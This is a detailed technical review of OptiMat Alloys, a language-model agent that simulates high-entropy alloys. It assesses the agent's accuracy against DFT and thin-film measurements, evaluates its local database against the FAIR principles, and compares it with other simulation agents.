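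Block size hardly matters for this alloy. Between 48 and 500 atoms, the average formation energies differ by at most 1 meV/atom and the bulk moduli by at most 2 GPa. Hu and Turlo conclude that 48 atoms are enough for bulk thermodynamic properties if the potential is accurate. But CoCrFeNi is an easy case because 48 atoms divide into exactly 12 of each metal. For a six-metal alloy with uneven shares, the atom counts have to be rounded, and the 21 kinds of atom pair are harder to balance in a small block.

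A user with limited time should try a second and third potential before adding more arrangements. MACE takes about 80 minutes to compute the elastic constants of fifteen 54-atom blocks, or just over five minutes per block. Computing one block with all three potentials would probably take less than half an hour, and would reveal a much larger uncertainty than computing the other fourteen arrangements.

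No potential is the most accurate for every property. MACE comes closest to DFT for the formation energy and NequIP for the lattice constant, but NequIP underestimates the thermal expansion by 12%. ORB, the program's default, gives a bulk modulus 16% below the closest comparable DFT value. For the stiffness of CoCrFeNi, the program gives a Young's modulus of 179 GPa with the default settings and 225 GPa with MACE.

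The DFT column has two values for stiffness because the reference calculations used two methods. The lower values come from VASP, with a block of atoms much like the program's own. The higher ones come from EMTO-CPA, which embeds each metal in an averaged surrounding instead of using a block of distinct atoms. Hu and Turlo consider the VASP values the better comparison and judge MACE the closest to them. MACE is closest on bulk modulus, at 173 GPa against 172, but its C₄₄ is 24% too high, which pushes its Young's modulus 15% above the VASP result. ORB's Young's modulus is only 8% below it. The preprint describes ORB as too low on every elastic constant, yet its C₄₄ of 113 GPa is slightly above VASP's 109.

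Measurements don't settle which potential is right. Nanoindentation, which presses a fine diamond tip into a sample, gave 172 GPa for milled powder and 208 GPa for a thin film. Hu and Turlo expect heat, leftover pores and strain to put both values below that of a perfect crystal. Heat alone has a modest effect. With MACE, the bulk modulus drops from 173 GPa for motionless atoms to about 167 GPa at 300 kelvin. With NequIP, it drops from 183 GPa, also to about 167 GPa, which is surprising for the potential that predicts the least expansion. Part of NequIP's drop may come from a change of method, because the program computes the motionless and 300-kelvin values differently, one from small deformations and the other from a curve through widely spaced volumes.

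### Agreement between potentials

All three potentials were trained on PBE calculations, so they can share an error. For example, their heat capacities in the table agree to within half a percent, at 0.422 to 0.424 J/g/K, but the measured value is about 6% higher. A user who estimated the uncertainty from the spread between potentials would report a value more than ten times too small.

The cause in this case is probably physics that the program leaves out. Atomic vibrations in a simple solid contribute at most about 3R per mole of atoms to the heat capacity at constant volume, which is 0.44 J/g/K for this alloy. The measured value is higher, even though the vibrations haven't quite reached that limit at 300 kelvin. Thermal expansion accounts for some of the difference. Changes in magnetism and in the electrons could account for the rest, but the program computes neither.

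The densities have a similar problem, with all three 1–2% too high. If the measured sample had no pores, its density corresponds to a lattice constant of 3.574 Å at room temperature, whereas MACE's density corresponds to 3.550 Å. MACE therefore underestimates the lattice constant by about 0.7%, which matters for the films below.

Disagreement between the potentials is more informative than agreement. If their results range from 144 to 183 GPa, at least one potential is well off, and a DFT calculation may be worthwhile. Hu and Turlo similarly describe the comparison as a first filter that measures precision (whether methods reproduce one another's results) and leaves accuracy to DFT and experiment.

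### What 78 meV/atom means for stability

Hu and Turlo used DFT on a block of 108 atoms to calculate a formation energy of 77.9 meV/atom for CoCrFeNi. They cite an earlier DFT study by Tamm and colleagues that found 76.7 meV/atom.

Mixing entropy has to make up for this energy before the alloy is more stable than its separate metals. For four metals in equal shares, the entropy is k ln 4, or 0.1195 meV per kelvin for each atom, so the two balance when

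T = 77.9 / 0.1195 ≈ 650 K

which is about 380 °C. With the formation energies from the three potentials, the balance lies anywhere between 570 K (NequIP) and 710 K (MACE), so a 17 meV/atom disagreement becomes an uncertainty of 140 degrees.

The 650 K estimate compares the random alloy only with four pure metals. Vibrations would shift it, and so would short-range order, which lowers both the energy and the entropy of the alloy. Other competing phases matter more. If the same atoms could form a set of ordered compounds with an energy 20 meV/atom below that of the pure metals, the random alloy would be more stable than them only above about 820 K, even if vibrations had no effect. OptiMat Alloys doesn't search for competing phases, so it can't determine whether 650 K is close to the real limit.

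*Nanocrystalline equiatomic CoCrFeNi alloy thin films* (2021), a study of whether sputtered CoCrFeNi is really a single FCC phase, cites an experiment in which the closely related Cantor alloy started as a single phase and decomposed into other phases during long heating at intermediate temperatures. Hu and Turlo call CoCrFeNi metastable, meaning that it persists at room temperature only because its atoms hardly move.

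### A film with hundreds of alloys

For the second test, Hu and Turlo used measurements by Wang, Pethö and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy alloy mapping in the Co-Cr-Fe-Mo-Ni-W compositional library*. Wang's group deposited a film 3 micrometres thick on a silicon crystal by magnetron sputtering, in which a plasma knocks atoms out of metal targets and the atoms land on a nearby surface. Each spot receives more of the metals whose targets are closest, so the share of each metal varied between about 5% and 40% across a single sample. The group mapped the film's crystal structure with X-rays and its stiffness and hardness with nanoindentation.

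Most of the compositions solidified as amorphous metal. BCC crystals formed near the tungsten and molybdenum targets, and HCP crystals formed near the cobalt and nickel ones. OptiMat Alloys models only crystals, so it cannot represent most of the film. If a user asked about an amorphous spot, it would still return an energy for BCC or FCC, with no indication that the film had not crystallised there.

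Hu and Turlo picked one composition from each crystalline region and computed 15 arrangements of each with MACE.

| | Tungsten-rich alloy | Cobalt-rich alloy |
|---|---|---|
| Composition (%) | 7.6 Co, 19.3 Cr, 8.4 Fe, 20.7 Mo, 9.1 Ni, 34.9 W | 38 Co, 10.2 Cr, 15 Fe, 8.4 Mo, 21.3 Ni, 7.1 W |
| Structure predicted | BCC, over FCC | FCC, over HCP |
| Structure in the film | BCC | HCP |
| Lattice constant a, computed at room temperature (Å) | 3.054 | 2.554 (as HCP) |
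| Lattice constant a, measured (Å) | 3.08–3.11 | 2.510–2.522 |
| Young's modulus, computed (GPa) | 236 | 215 |
| Young's modulus, measured (GPa) | 199 | 152–168 |

The measured lattice constants are for whole crystalline regions, so they don't correspond to the exact compositions simulated. Hu and Turlo quote a hardness of 7.8 GPa alongside the stiffness of 199 GPa. According to Wang and colleagues, that hardness comes from a spot with 25.6% chromium and 16.4% molybdenum, which is six percentage points more chromium and four fewer of molybdenum than in the simulated alloy. If the stiffness came from the same spot, it is also for a slightly different material.

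A rule of thumb based on the average number of valence electrons per atom gives the same two structures without simulation. Chromium, molybdenum and tungsten have 6 valence electrons, iron has 8, cobalt 9 and nickel 10. *Mapping the microstructure and the mechanical performance* (Nagy, Wątroba and colleagues, 2024) describes an average above 8 as favouring FCC and one below about 6.9 as favouring BCC. The tungsten-rich alloy averages 6.76, which favours BCC, and the cobalt-rich one averages 8.29, which favours FCC. MACE's correct answer for the first alloy is therefore a weak test of the program, though the rule doesn't give energy, density or stiffness.

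### Pores and stiffness

Both computed Young's moduli are higher than the measured ones, by 19% for the tungsten-rich alloy and 28–41% for the cobalt-rich one. For the tungsten-rich alloy, Hu and Turlo mainly blame pores, which take up 4–8% of the area in cross-sections of the film. They don't explain the larger gap for the cobalt-rich alloy. Wang and colleagues likewise found that pores significantly reduced the hardness.

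A standard estimate for scattered round pores is that each percent of pore volume lowers Young's modulus by about two percent. Pores of 4–8% would then lower it by 8–16%. Heat takes off a little more: between absolute zero and 300 kelvin, MACE's bulk modulus falls by 4% for the tungsten-rich alloy and 3% for the other. If Young's modulus softens by the same fractions, the expected values are

- 190–208 GPa for the tungsten-rich alloy, against 199 measured
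- 175–192 GPa for the cobalt-rich alloy, against 152–168 measured.

Pores and heat can thus account for the first gap but leave part of the second.

Pores in sputtered films are often long channels between columns of metal, which can weaken a film more than round holes do. Nagy and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Wang's, studied a film of cobalt, chromium, copper, iron, nickel and zinc. Its stiffest spot had 0.5% pores and a modulus of 119 GPa, and its softest had 5.2% pores and a modulus of 63 GPa. That is 47% lower, whereas the rule for round pores predicts a difference of about 9%. But the two spots also differed in composition, zinc-rich oxide had formed between the columns, and the microscope images miss small pores. Nagy's group measured pores at too few spots to derive a formula that might correct the values in Wang's film.

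Another possible cause is MACE itself. For CoCrFeNi it gave a Young's modulus 15% above the comparable DFT value, and the cobalt-rich alloy consists mostly of the same four metals. Correcting the range of 175–192 GPa for the same error gives 152–166 GPa, almost exactly what Wang's group measured. The close agreement is partly luck, since the pore estimate is crude. The same correction would make the tungsten-rich alloy's modulus too low, though MACE may err differently for an alloy that is three quarters tungsten, molybdenum and chromium. Still, the CoCrFeNi results suggest that MACE accounts for part of the gap between simulation and measurement for the cobalt-rich alloy.

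The group's earlier film of cobalt, chromium, iron and nickel is a better test, because Nagy and colleagues report no significant porosity in it. With the four metals in nearly equal shares, such a film had a modulus of 208 GPa. MACE gave 225 GPa (8% higher), NequIP 218 GPa (5% higher) and ORB 179 GPa (14% lower). On this test, MACE and NequIP look reasonable, and ORB, the default potential, looks too soft.

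### Strain and the direction of the X-rays

The computed lattice constants also differ from the film's. They are 0.8–1.8% smaller for the tungsten-rich alloy and 1.3–1.8% larger for the cobalt-rich one. Hu and Turlo infer that the silicon stretches the BCC part of the film and compresses the HCP part.

A stretched film is under stress, which can be estimated as

σ = E ε / (1 − ν)

where ε is the strain in the plane of the film and ν is Poisson's ratio, about 0.35 here. With the measured modulus of 199 GPa, strains of 0.8–1.8% require 2.6–5.6 GPa. A metal usually yields at about a third of its hardness, which for 7.8 GPa is 2.6. The film could therefore just about sustain the smallest strain in that range, and strain alone is unlikely to explain the rest.

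An error like MACE's for CoCrFeNi could explain some of the gap. If MACE also underestimated the tungsten-rich alloy's lattice constant by 0.7%, the corrected value would be 3.075 Å, close to the lower end of the measured range. But PBE tends to overestimate the lattice constants of heavy metals, so the correction for this alloy might be smaller or even have the opposite sign.

Even the sign of the strain depends on which spacing the X-rays measured. Stretching a film along its surface moves the atomic planes perpendicular to the surface apart and thins the film, which brings the planes parallel to the surface closer together. A larger lattice constant means stretching along the surface only if the X-rays measured the spacing of the perpendicular planes.

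X-ray diffraction measures the spacing of planes that reflect the beam like a mirror, so their orientation follows from the directions of the incoming and outgoing rays. In the copper- and zinc-containing film, Nagy and colleagues aimed the beam at 3.84° to the surface, with a wavelength of 0.0238 nanometres. For a BCC crystal with a lattice constant of 3.09 Å, Bragg's law puts the first reflection at an angle of

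θ = arcsin(λ/2d) = arcsin(0.0238 / 0.437) ≈ 3.1°

to the reflecting planes. For rays scattered straight up from the surface, those planes are tilted by only 0.7° from the surface itself. The measured spacing is then the one across the film's thickness.

If Wang and colleagues, who worked at the same synchrotron in Hamburg, used this geometry and evaluated the same rays, the strains have the opposite sign to those in the preprint. The BCC region would be compressed along the surface and the HCP region stretched. The size would hardly change, since for ν = 0.35 the strain across the film is about 1.08 times the strain along it. A flat detector can also record rays scattered sideways, from steeper planes, and averaging over all the rays would blur the distinction between strain across the film and strain along it. Without the exact geometry, the comparison can't show which way the film is strained.

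Another oddity of the HCP lattice is its small volume per atom. The measured dimensions give 11.3–11.4 Å³, about the same as the 11.4 Å³ calculated from the density of CoCrFeNi. Yet every spot in the film contains roughly 10% or more of molybdenum and tungsten, whose atoms are much larger than those of the other four metals. MACE's 11.8 Å³ for the cobalt-rich alloy is closer to the expected value. Wang and colleagues found that the HCP crystals have a very high density of stacking faults, where a layer of atoms sits in the wrong position. Heavy faulting distorts the X-ray peaks, so the lattice constants may be less certain than their narrow range suggests.

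### FCC predicted, HCP observed

For the cobalt-rich alloy, the program predicted the wrong structure, at least for the film. It calculated a lower free energy for FCC than for HCP from 0 to 600 K, by about 3 kJ/mol (31 meV/atom).

A gap of 31 meV/atom is about the size of the potentials' errors on general benchmarks and roughly twice their average error on Hu and Turlo's 28 alloys. The gap is more trustworthy than this comparison suggests, because errors partly cancel between two structures of the same composition. In both FCC and HCP, each atom has 12 nearest neighbours at the same distance, and the structures differ only in how the layers stack. An error in how strongly MACE binds tungsten to cobalt would therefore be nearly the same in both. Errors from magnetism may cancel less well, because iron, cobalt and nickel make up 74% of this alloy and their magnetic moments can differ between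 the two structures.

Still, the gap is suspiciously large. In typical DFT calculations, FCC is only about 25 meV/atom more stable than HCP even for pure nickel, a firmly FCC metal, while for pure cobalt HCP is more stable by about 20 meV/atom. An alloy with more cobalt than nickel is unlikely to favour FCC more strongly than pure nickel does.

The sizes of the blocks may be responsible. Hu and Turlo used 54 atoms for HCP and 48 for FCC, so the two blocks can't have identical compositions. They list the shares for the HCP block. The rounding rule that reproduces those shares gives the numbers below for the FCC block. The last column lists typical PBE energies of the pure metals on VASP's scale.

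| Metal | Atoms in HCP block | Atoms in FCC block | Energy of pure metal (eV/atom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 21 (38.9%) | 18 (37.5%) | −7.1 |
| Chromium | 5 (9.3%) | 5 (10.4%) | −9.5 |
| Iron | 8 (14.8%) | 7 (14.6%) | −8.3 |
| Molybdenum | 5 (9.3%) | 4 (8.3%) | −10.9 |
| Nickel | 11 (20.4%) | 10 (20.8%) | −5.6 |
| Tungsten | 4 (7.4%) | 4 (8.3%) | −13.0 |

Weighted by these shares, the pure metals' energies average −7.98 eV/atom for the HCP recipe and −8.02 eV/atom for the FCC recipe. This gives FCC an advantage of nearly 40 meV/atom that is unrelated to its crystal structure. A formation energy removes this advantage by subtracting the pure metals' energies. The preprint's free-energy formula starts from the total energy of the block, and the main text doesn't mention this subtraction.

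If Hu and Turlo plotted the uncorrected energies, the composition mismatch shifts the energy difference by more than the reported gap of 31 meV/atom. Correcting for it would make HCP lower in energy by a few meV/atom, in agreement with the film. If they subtracted the energies of the pure metals, the gap stands. Either comparing the formation energies of the stored blocks or building both structures with the same composition would settle this in minutes. The BCC prediction for the tungsten-rich alloy holds either way, because the mismatch would have favoured FCC there, and BCC still had the lower energy.

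The fixed shape of the HCP block, by contrast, can be ruled out as the cause. The program holds the block's c/a ratio at 1.633, and the film's ratio is about 1.64. Even a 1% mismatch would raise the energy by less than 0.5 meV/atom.

Hu and Turlo attribute the disagreement to the film. They argue that FCC may be the stable structure in a solid block of metal, and that stress, short-range order or the way the film grew could have produced HCP in the film. Growth is a plausible cause. The film that Nagy and colleagues studied grew to 2–3 micrometres in one hour at room temperature, or about three layers of atoms per second. An atom that lands in the wrong place has a fraction of a second to move before the next layer buries it. That whole film should have been FCC according to the valence-electron rule, but more than half of it was BCC or a mixture of FCC and BCC.

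Other sputtered films differ from solid blocks in the same direction as Wang's. In *Unique phase transformation in high entropy alloy films*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared films of two iron-manganese-cobalt alloys, one with chromium and one with nickel, with solid samples of the same compositions. The first film was entirely HCP and the second was a mixture of HCP and FCC. They attribute the change from FCC to the small size of the structures in the film. In *High pressure synthesis of a hexagonal close-packed phase of the high-entropy alloy*, Tracy and colleagues (2016) made an HCP form of the normally FCC Cantor alloy by compressing it. Outside conditions can evidently affect which of the two structures this family of alloys forms.

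The film's composition may also be less uniform than that of the simulated alloy. In *Exploration of high-entropy alloys and metallic glasses*, Wang, Pethö and colleagues (2026) studied a later film of six other metals and found that the metals were unevenly distributed within the crystalline columns, because growing columns block some incoming atoms from reaching their surroundings. If the cobalt-rich film grew in the same way, part of it had a different composition from the simulated alloy.

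The stacking faults make the contradiction milder. HCP layers alternate between two positions and FCC layers cycle through three, so a fault in an HCP crystal creates a thin slice of FCC. A film with very many faults is partway between the two structures. Such a film would be easy to explain if the two structures had nearly equal energies, and harder to explain if FCC were more stable by 31 meV/atom.

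To separate these explanations, a laboratory could melt the cobalt-rich alloy, heat it long enough for the atoms to settle, and check whether it is FCC. A quicker step would be to repeat the calculation with NequIP and ORB, as the program's first error check is meant to do. Hu and Turlo report both six-metal alloys with MACE alone, so this check is missing for the one prediction that contradicts an experiment. The full set of properties takes about 3.5 hours per composition with MACE, but relaxing the stored blocks with a second potential would take minutes.

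## The database that grows with each question

OptiMat Alloys adds every structure it builds to a database on the user's computer. Hu and Turlo call this a "living database". The program saves the relaxed positions of the atoms along with the computed properties, so a user can repeat a calculation with a second potential within minutes.

### What the program stores

The database uses SQLite, a common format that keeps all the data in one file. Each entry lists the composition, crystal structure, number of atoms, potential, energies, density, lattice constant and share of atoms still in the requested crystal pattern. The program can search these values directly. After a thermal calculation, it can also search the heat capacity, thermal expansion and bulk modulus at 300 kelvin.

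Elastic constants and temperature curves contain too many numbers for a search field, so the program attaches them to the entry as a block of data, along with the shear modulus and Young's modulus. The program can list all alloys with densities below 8 g/cm³ by filtering one field, but to list the stiffest alloys it has to open the attached data of every entry. That makes no difference with a few hundred entries but could slow down a shared database with millions.

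Each entry also has a provenance record with the potential's name and version and the simulation settings. If someone recomputes a structure with another potential, the new entry links back to the original. A reader can then find out why two values for the same alloy differ. The fields that Hu and Turlo list don't include the agent's written interpretation, so a mistaken explanation in one conversation doesn't enter the data used in the next.

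### When a stored result counts as a match

The agent allows the composition to differ slightly when it looks for a stored alloy with the same crystal structure and number of atoms. The main text of the preprint doesn't specify the tolerance, and no single value suits every block size. The recipe for the tungsten-rich alloy specifies 8.4% iron, but the 54-atom block contains 9.3%. If the program compares the recipe with the actual block, it needs a tolerance of about 0.9 percentage points to find its earlier result. With the same tolerance, it would treat two 500-atom blocks as identical even if they differed by four iron atoms. A user studying small changes in composition would need to check the exact composition of whatever the agent returns.

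The matching rule that Hu and Turlo describe also leaves out the potential. For CoCrFeNi, a stored bulk modulus could be 144 GPa (ORB) or 173 GPa (MACE), so the answer depends on which entry the agent picks. The database can filter by potential, but only if the language model includes that condition in its search. Users can avoid the problem by naming the potential in their question.

### How separate groups could merge their databases

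If two laboratories each number their structures 1, 2, 3 and so on, merging the two lists creates conflicts. OptiMat Alloys avoids this with its random identifiers, which are of the type UUID4. Each has 128 binary digits, of which six are fixed and 122 are random, so there are 2¹²², or about 5 × 10³⁶, possible identifiers. The probability that any two of n structures share one is approximately

p ≈ n² / (2 × 2¹²²)

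For a billion structures, the chance that any two share an identifier is about 10⁻¹⁹, so laboratories can create identifiers without consulting one another or a central registry. The links between original and recomputed structures use the same identifiers, so they still work when databases are merged.

The identifiers can be used to detect copies of the same entry in two databases, but not independent simulations of the same alloy by two groups. These repeated simulations are useful because each one adds a new arrangement of the atoms, but they limit how quickly a merged database covers new alloys. Hu and Turlo expect the merged database to grow N times as fast with N groups. This is true of the number of structures, but the number of different alloys grows that fast only if the groups choose different ones.

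They also estimate that one researcher could add hundreds of entries a week. At 300 a week, one group would need about 49 years to compute a single structure for each of the 766,480 possible sets of four metals. A hundred groups could do it in six months if they never picked the same set. But many would start with the same few popular metals, so broad coverage would probably require some coordination.

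When Hu and Turlo revised their preprint in May 2026, they wrote that a cloud version of the database, which would collect results from all users, was "under development". When AZoM described the database in November, it mentioned traceability, reuse and future benchmarking, but no connection between users. It is unclear whether the cloud version has launched since. Until it does, researchers have to exchange and combine their database files themselves.

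### How far a local database is FAIR

The preprint's title describes the database as FAIR, which stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A large group of researchers led by Mark Wilkinson published these principles in 2016 to help people and their software find and reuse research data. A database on one person's computer meets some of these principles better than others.

| Principle | Main requirements | Local OptiMat Alloys database |
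|---|---|---|
| Findable | A unique, lasting identifier and an entry in a searchable index | Unique identifiers, but only the local user can search |
| Accessible | Anyone with permission can retrieve the data by a standard method | Outsiders have no way to retrieve an entry |
| Interoperable | Common formats and terms | Exports standard crystal files (CIF, POSCAR) and tables (CSV) |
| Reusable | Known origin and a clear licence | Detailed provenance; the owner has to choose a licence |

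The FAIR principles allow restricted access, so a company could keep its alloys confidential and still comply. But other people should at least be able to learn that the data exist and how to request them. Hu and Turlo count the database as accessible because of the local copy and the planned mergers. This part of their claim depends on future work, so their statement that asking a question automatically produces FAIR data is premature.

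The reference DFT calculations that Hu and Turlo deposited in Materials Cloud meet more of the requirements, because the record has a permanent identifier (a DOI) and a licence that lets anyone reuse the data with credit. A laboratory could deposit its OptiMat Alloys results there too, but it would have to upload them by hand, a step that Hu and Turlo want to eliminate.

### Comparison with curated repositories

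Established repositories collect data in different ways. A dedicated team runs the calculations for the Materials Project. Researchers submit their own data to Materials Cloud, where editors review it. NOMAD accepts open uploads and extracts their contents automatically. Institutes can also run local copies of NOMAD, called Oases, that share descriptions of their data with the central site. Hu and Turlo have a similar arrangement in mind for OptiMat Alloys.

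Unlike these repositories, OptiMat Alloys can simulate an alloy that nobody has entered yet. But the repositories keep central copies, so the data aren't lost if one researcher's hard disk fails, and other scientists can cite them. Editorial review also means that someone other than the person who ran the simulation has looked at the submission. Hu and Turlo argue that OptiMat Alloys doesn't need record-by-record review because it computes every entry in the same way.

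### The first 491 structures

In April 2026, the developers' database held 491 structures, which they had added on 54 days during six months of development and testing. Of these, 360 (73%) were FCC crystals, 65 were BCC and 61 were HCP.

| Number of metals | Structures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 4% |
| 2 | 127 | 26% |
| 3 | 28 | 6% |
| 4 | 136 | 28% |
| 5 | 11 | 2% |
| 6 or more | 166 | 34% |

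These counts add up to 487, which leaves four of the 491 structures unexplained in the main text. The database must contain far fewer than 491 different alloys, because the developers usually built many arrangements of each. The tests on CoCrFeNi alone required 120 structures, with 15 arrangements for each of eight combinations of potential and block size. The two six-metal alloys required another 60. If all 180 are in the database, more than a third of its structures represent just three alloys.

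All 180 structures contain cobalt, chromium, iron and nickel, but in their preprint Hu and Turlo count only 35 appearances of cobalt, 44 of chromium, 42 of iron and 117 of nickel. They may have counted repeated arrangements of an alloy once, or kept some of the test results in another database. Copper appears most often, 125 times, because they often used copper–nickel mixtures and noble-metal alloys as test cases. The contents therefore reflect what the developers needed for testing and are a poor guide to what metallurgists would ask.

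Hu and Turlo acknowledge that their contribution is the design of the database, "not the current database scale". The database is still so small that a new user who asks about an unusual alloy will almost always have to run a simulation.

### What uniform procedures guarantee

Repositories that accept data from many groups contain results obtained with different programs, settings and reference energies. Two formation energies may differ only because the groups used different energies for the pure metals. In OptiMat Alloys, the same code builds, relaxes and analyses every structure, so two entries computed with the same potential and settings are directly comparable.

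The entries aren't all calculated the same way. Users can choose among eight versions of the three potentials, and the language model can loosen the force threshold or change the length of the search for a random-looking arrangement. In a shared database, some groups would also run older or modified versions of the program. Anyone combining the results would first have to sort them by how they were calculated, because averaging a MACE formation energy of 85 meV/atom with a NequIP value of 68 for the same alloy, for example, would give a number that neither method produced.

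Uniform procedures also repeat any systematic error in every entry. Suppose a potential has a systematic error b for some property, and the results for different arrangements scatter around their average with a standard deviation s. The typical error of an average over n arrangements is then

error = √(b² + s²/n)

More data shrink only the second term, the random error. ORB gives an average bulk modulus of 143 GPa for 48-atom blocks of CoCrFeNi, with a scatter of about 3 GPa, while the comparable DFT value is 172 GPa. Averaging 15 arrangements reduces the random error to 0.8 GPa, and averaging 1,500 would reduce it to 0.08 GPa. The total error stays at 29 GPa in both cases, so a user who saw only the shrinking error bar would become more confident in a wrong value.

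Comparisons between alloys are safer if the error is consistent across them. A potential that made every alloy 10% too soft would still rank them correctly. But the size of the error can depend on the metals and the crystal structure. The program may also have procedural errors that affect only some comparisons. The result for the cobalt-rich alloy suggests that it might compare FCC and HCP energies without correcting for small differences in composition between the blocks. If so, the same flaw distorts other comparisons between FCC and HCP.

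The database keeps the atomic positions, so users can correct many entries at once when a better potential appears. A workstation that takes three to seven minutes per 500-atom block could recompute 491 blocks in one to two and a half days. This would remove errors specific to the old potential, but the blocks would still represent perfectly random mixtures.

### Whether someone else can repeat a result

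Hu and Turlo write that reproducing an agent's result requires using the same version of the same potential, the same random choices during the simulation, and the same language model. Saving the atomic positions accounts for most of the randomness. Another researcher who loads them and runs the same potential should get the same energy, apart from tiny numerical differences.

A copy of the program with an empty database will build a new arrangement of atoms for the same question, so its answer should agree with the first only within the usual scatter. For the bulk modulus of CoCrFeNi with MACE, that scatter is about 2 GPa in a 48-atom block.

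The language model has less influence on the numbers, but it can change some settings, and its provider may update or withdraw it without notice, so repeating a conversation might lead to different tool calls. Researchers publishing a result should therefore cite the stored entry and its settings instead of the question that produced it. Hu and Turlo note that no standard format yet records the whole chain from language model to potential.

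### A correct comparison with a contradictory explanation

Hu and Turlo had the agent compare CoCrFeNi with Co4Cr10Fe5Mo11Ni5W19, a tungsten-rich BCC alloy. The agent used only stored MACE results and correctly reported that the BCC alloy's bulk modulus is 48% higher.

The developers present this as a comparison that neither original user had planned, although both sets of results come from the developers' own tests. They also suggest that it shows the effect of adding molybdenum and tungsten to CoCrFeNi. But the two alloys also differ in crystal structure and in the proportions of the other four metals, so those additions may not account for the whole 48%. The developers had also built FCC versions of the tungsten-rich alloy. Computing the stiffness of those versions would separate the effect of composition from that of crystal structure.

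In its explanation, the agent then mistakenly drew opposite conclusions about ductility from Poisson's ratio and the Pugh ratio, K/G. The values below show that both ratios support the same conclusion. The preprint gives K and E, and the other rows follow from them.

| | Tungsten-rich BCC alloy | FCC CoCrFeNi |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus K (GPa) | 258 | 173 |
| Young's modulus E (GPa) | 236 | 225 |
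| Shear modulus G (GPa) | 88 | 88 |
| Pugh ratio K/G | 2.95 | 1.97 |
| Poisson's ratio ν | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The two ratios can never rank a pair of alloys differently, because the program computes both from the same K and G. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for Poisson's ratio by G gives

ν = (3r − 2) / (6r + 2), with r = K/G

The slope of this function is 18/(6r + 2)², which is always positive, so ν rises whenever K/G rises. The usual thresholds also coincide, since r = 1.75 gives exactly ν = 0.26, the value above which metallurgists often expect a metal to be ductile. Poisson's ratio therefore adds no independent evidence about ductility, and an answer that presents it and K/G as separate indicators is misleading even when they agree.

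The mistake may have occurred because some papers define the Pugh ratio the other way round, as G/K, so that a low value indicates ductility. A language model that has learned both conventions could mix them up.

Even a consistent explanation could have been wrong about the metal. By both ratios, the tungsten-rich alloy should be more ductile than CoCrFeNi, which is well known for its ductility. A metallurgist would doubt this, since BCC metals are often brittle. Pure tungsten has a K/G of about 1.9 and passes the test, yet it is brittle at room temperature. The rule uses only elastic constants and doesn't account for how cracks and defects move through the crystal. Results like this need the expert interpretation that Turlo called for in the GGBA article.

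Hu and Turlo propose to reduce such errors with retrieval-augmented generation. The program would search a collection of trusted texts for relevant passages and add them to the language model's input before it answers. A passage about the Pugh ratio could include whether a high or low value suggests ductility, and that the rule is unreliable for BCC metals. But the model could still misread the passage. A few lines of ordinary code would be a more dependable way to prevent the contradiction. The tool that returns the elastic constants could also return a fixed statement of which alloy has the higher K/G and what that suggests.

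### Who could contribute

A database that grows through use needs users, so Hu and Turlo put much effort into making the program easy to install. They devised a scale of installation difficulty from 1 to 10. A website with nothing to install scores 1, a ready-made package scores 2, and software that users must compile themselves scores 7 or more. They rated OptiMat Alloys 2 because one command installs its container, and they consider programming skills unnecessary at that level.

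This seems fair for the installation itself, but the user needs Docker, the software that runs the container, and at many institutes only the IT department can install it. The run times in the preprint also depend on a workstation graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, which a metallurgy laboratory may not own.

Hu and Turlo expect the share of materials scientists who could contribute to the shared database to rise from 5–15% to 85–95%, which would mean six to nineteen times as many people. No user trial supports this estimate, and the 85–95% range assumes that nearly everyone who can type a question could contribute. A scientist would also need a reason to simulate alloys, the time to install the program and permission to share the results, which companies with patentable recipes are unlikely to give.

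A useful trial would give metallurgists with no simulation experience a computer and a few realistic questions, then record how many got the program running and reached a valid answer. It could also include the contradictory ductility explanation to see how many noticed the contradiction.

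## How other simulation agents work and what they have shown

Hu and Turlo let the language model choose which calculation to run, but they fixed the steps of each calculation in code. Some other developers let the model write the simulation script, some allow it only a few choices within a fixed procedure, and some ask it to propose the alloy itself. More freedom lets an agent handle more kinds of requests but gives it more ways to make mistakes.

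### Teams of agents that write their own scripts

In AtomAgents, which Alireza Ghafarollahi and Markus Buehler published in January 2025, agents based on GPT-4 worked together as planner, scientist and engineer to set up and run alloy simulations. Hu and Turlo point out that the system relied on hand-fitted potentials, which limited the combinations of metals it could simulate.

*Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations* (Vriza, Kornu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger team of agents, eleven in all, from Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. An administrator agent takes the user's request and assigns the work. One agent builds the crystal, another finds a potential (on the web if necessary), and another writes the input script for LAMMPS, a widely used program that simulates the motion of atoms. Others submit the job to a computing cluster and analyse the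 output. If the simulation crashes, a reviewer agent reads the error messages and the agents correct the script until it runs. The article appeared in December 2025, and Argonne announced the system to the press in August 2026, in *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials*.

Vriza and colleagues tested the agents on gold, iron, titanium, silicon, a nickel–copper alloy and a gold–copper alloy. A human expert repeated each simulation with the same starting structure and potential. For five of the six materials, the agents' and the expert's lattice constants and energies needed to pull the crystal apart matched to the last printed digit. For gold–copper, the lattice constants differed by 0.2% and the energies by 0.018%. The article's summary of the lattice results leaves the average error as a placeholder, "below x%".

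This agreement shows that the agents can operate the software, but not that their results are right, because the expert used the potential the agents had chosen. Vriza and colleagues write that the potential influences the results more than anything else, and that choosing it requires human oversight. But Argonne National Laboratory describes the system as an aid for novices, who are the least able to provide that oversight.

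Even the comparison with an expert can miss a mistake. For titanium, the agents and the expert both list two edges of the hexagonal crystal cell as 2.96 and 2.57 Å, although these edges must be equal. The smaller number is 2.96 × sin 120°, which is the width of the simulation box. Both apparently copied this width from the output instead of the edge length, so the table shows perfect agreement.

The agents can also waste computing time without anyone noticing. To find the vibrations of gold, they ran 192 force calculations, the number needed to move each of 32 atoms in six directions. Only a random alloy needs the full set; all atoms in a perfect gold crystal are equivalent, so moving one would have been enough.

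The agents had more to decide in the melting tests. They heat a block of atoms to melt half of it, and a model that can interpret images judges from a picture whether the split is about even. If it isn't, the agents adjust the simulation and run it again. Once it is, they heat the block until no solid is left. This gave a melting point of 1,604 kelvin for nickel–copper, although the article describes results from this method as upper bounds.

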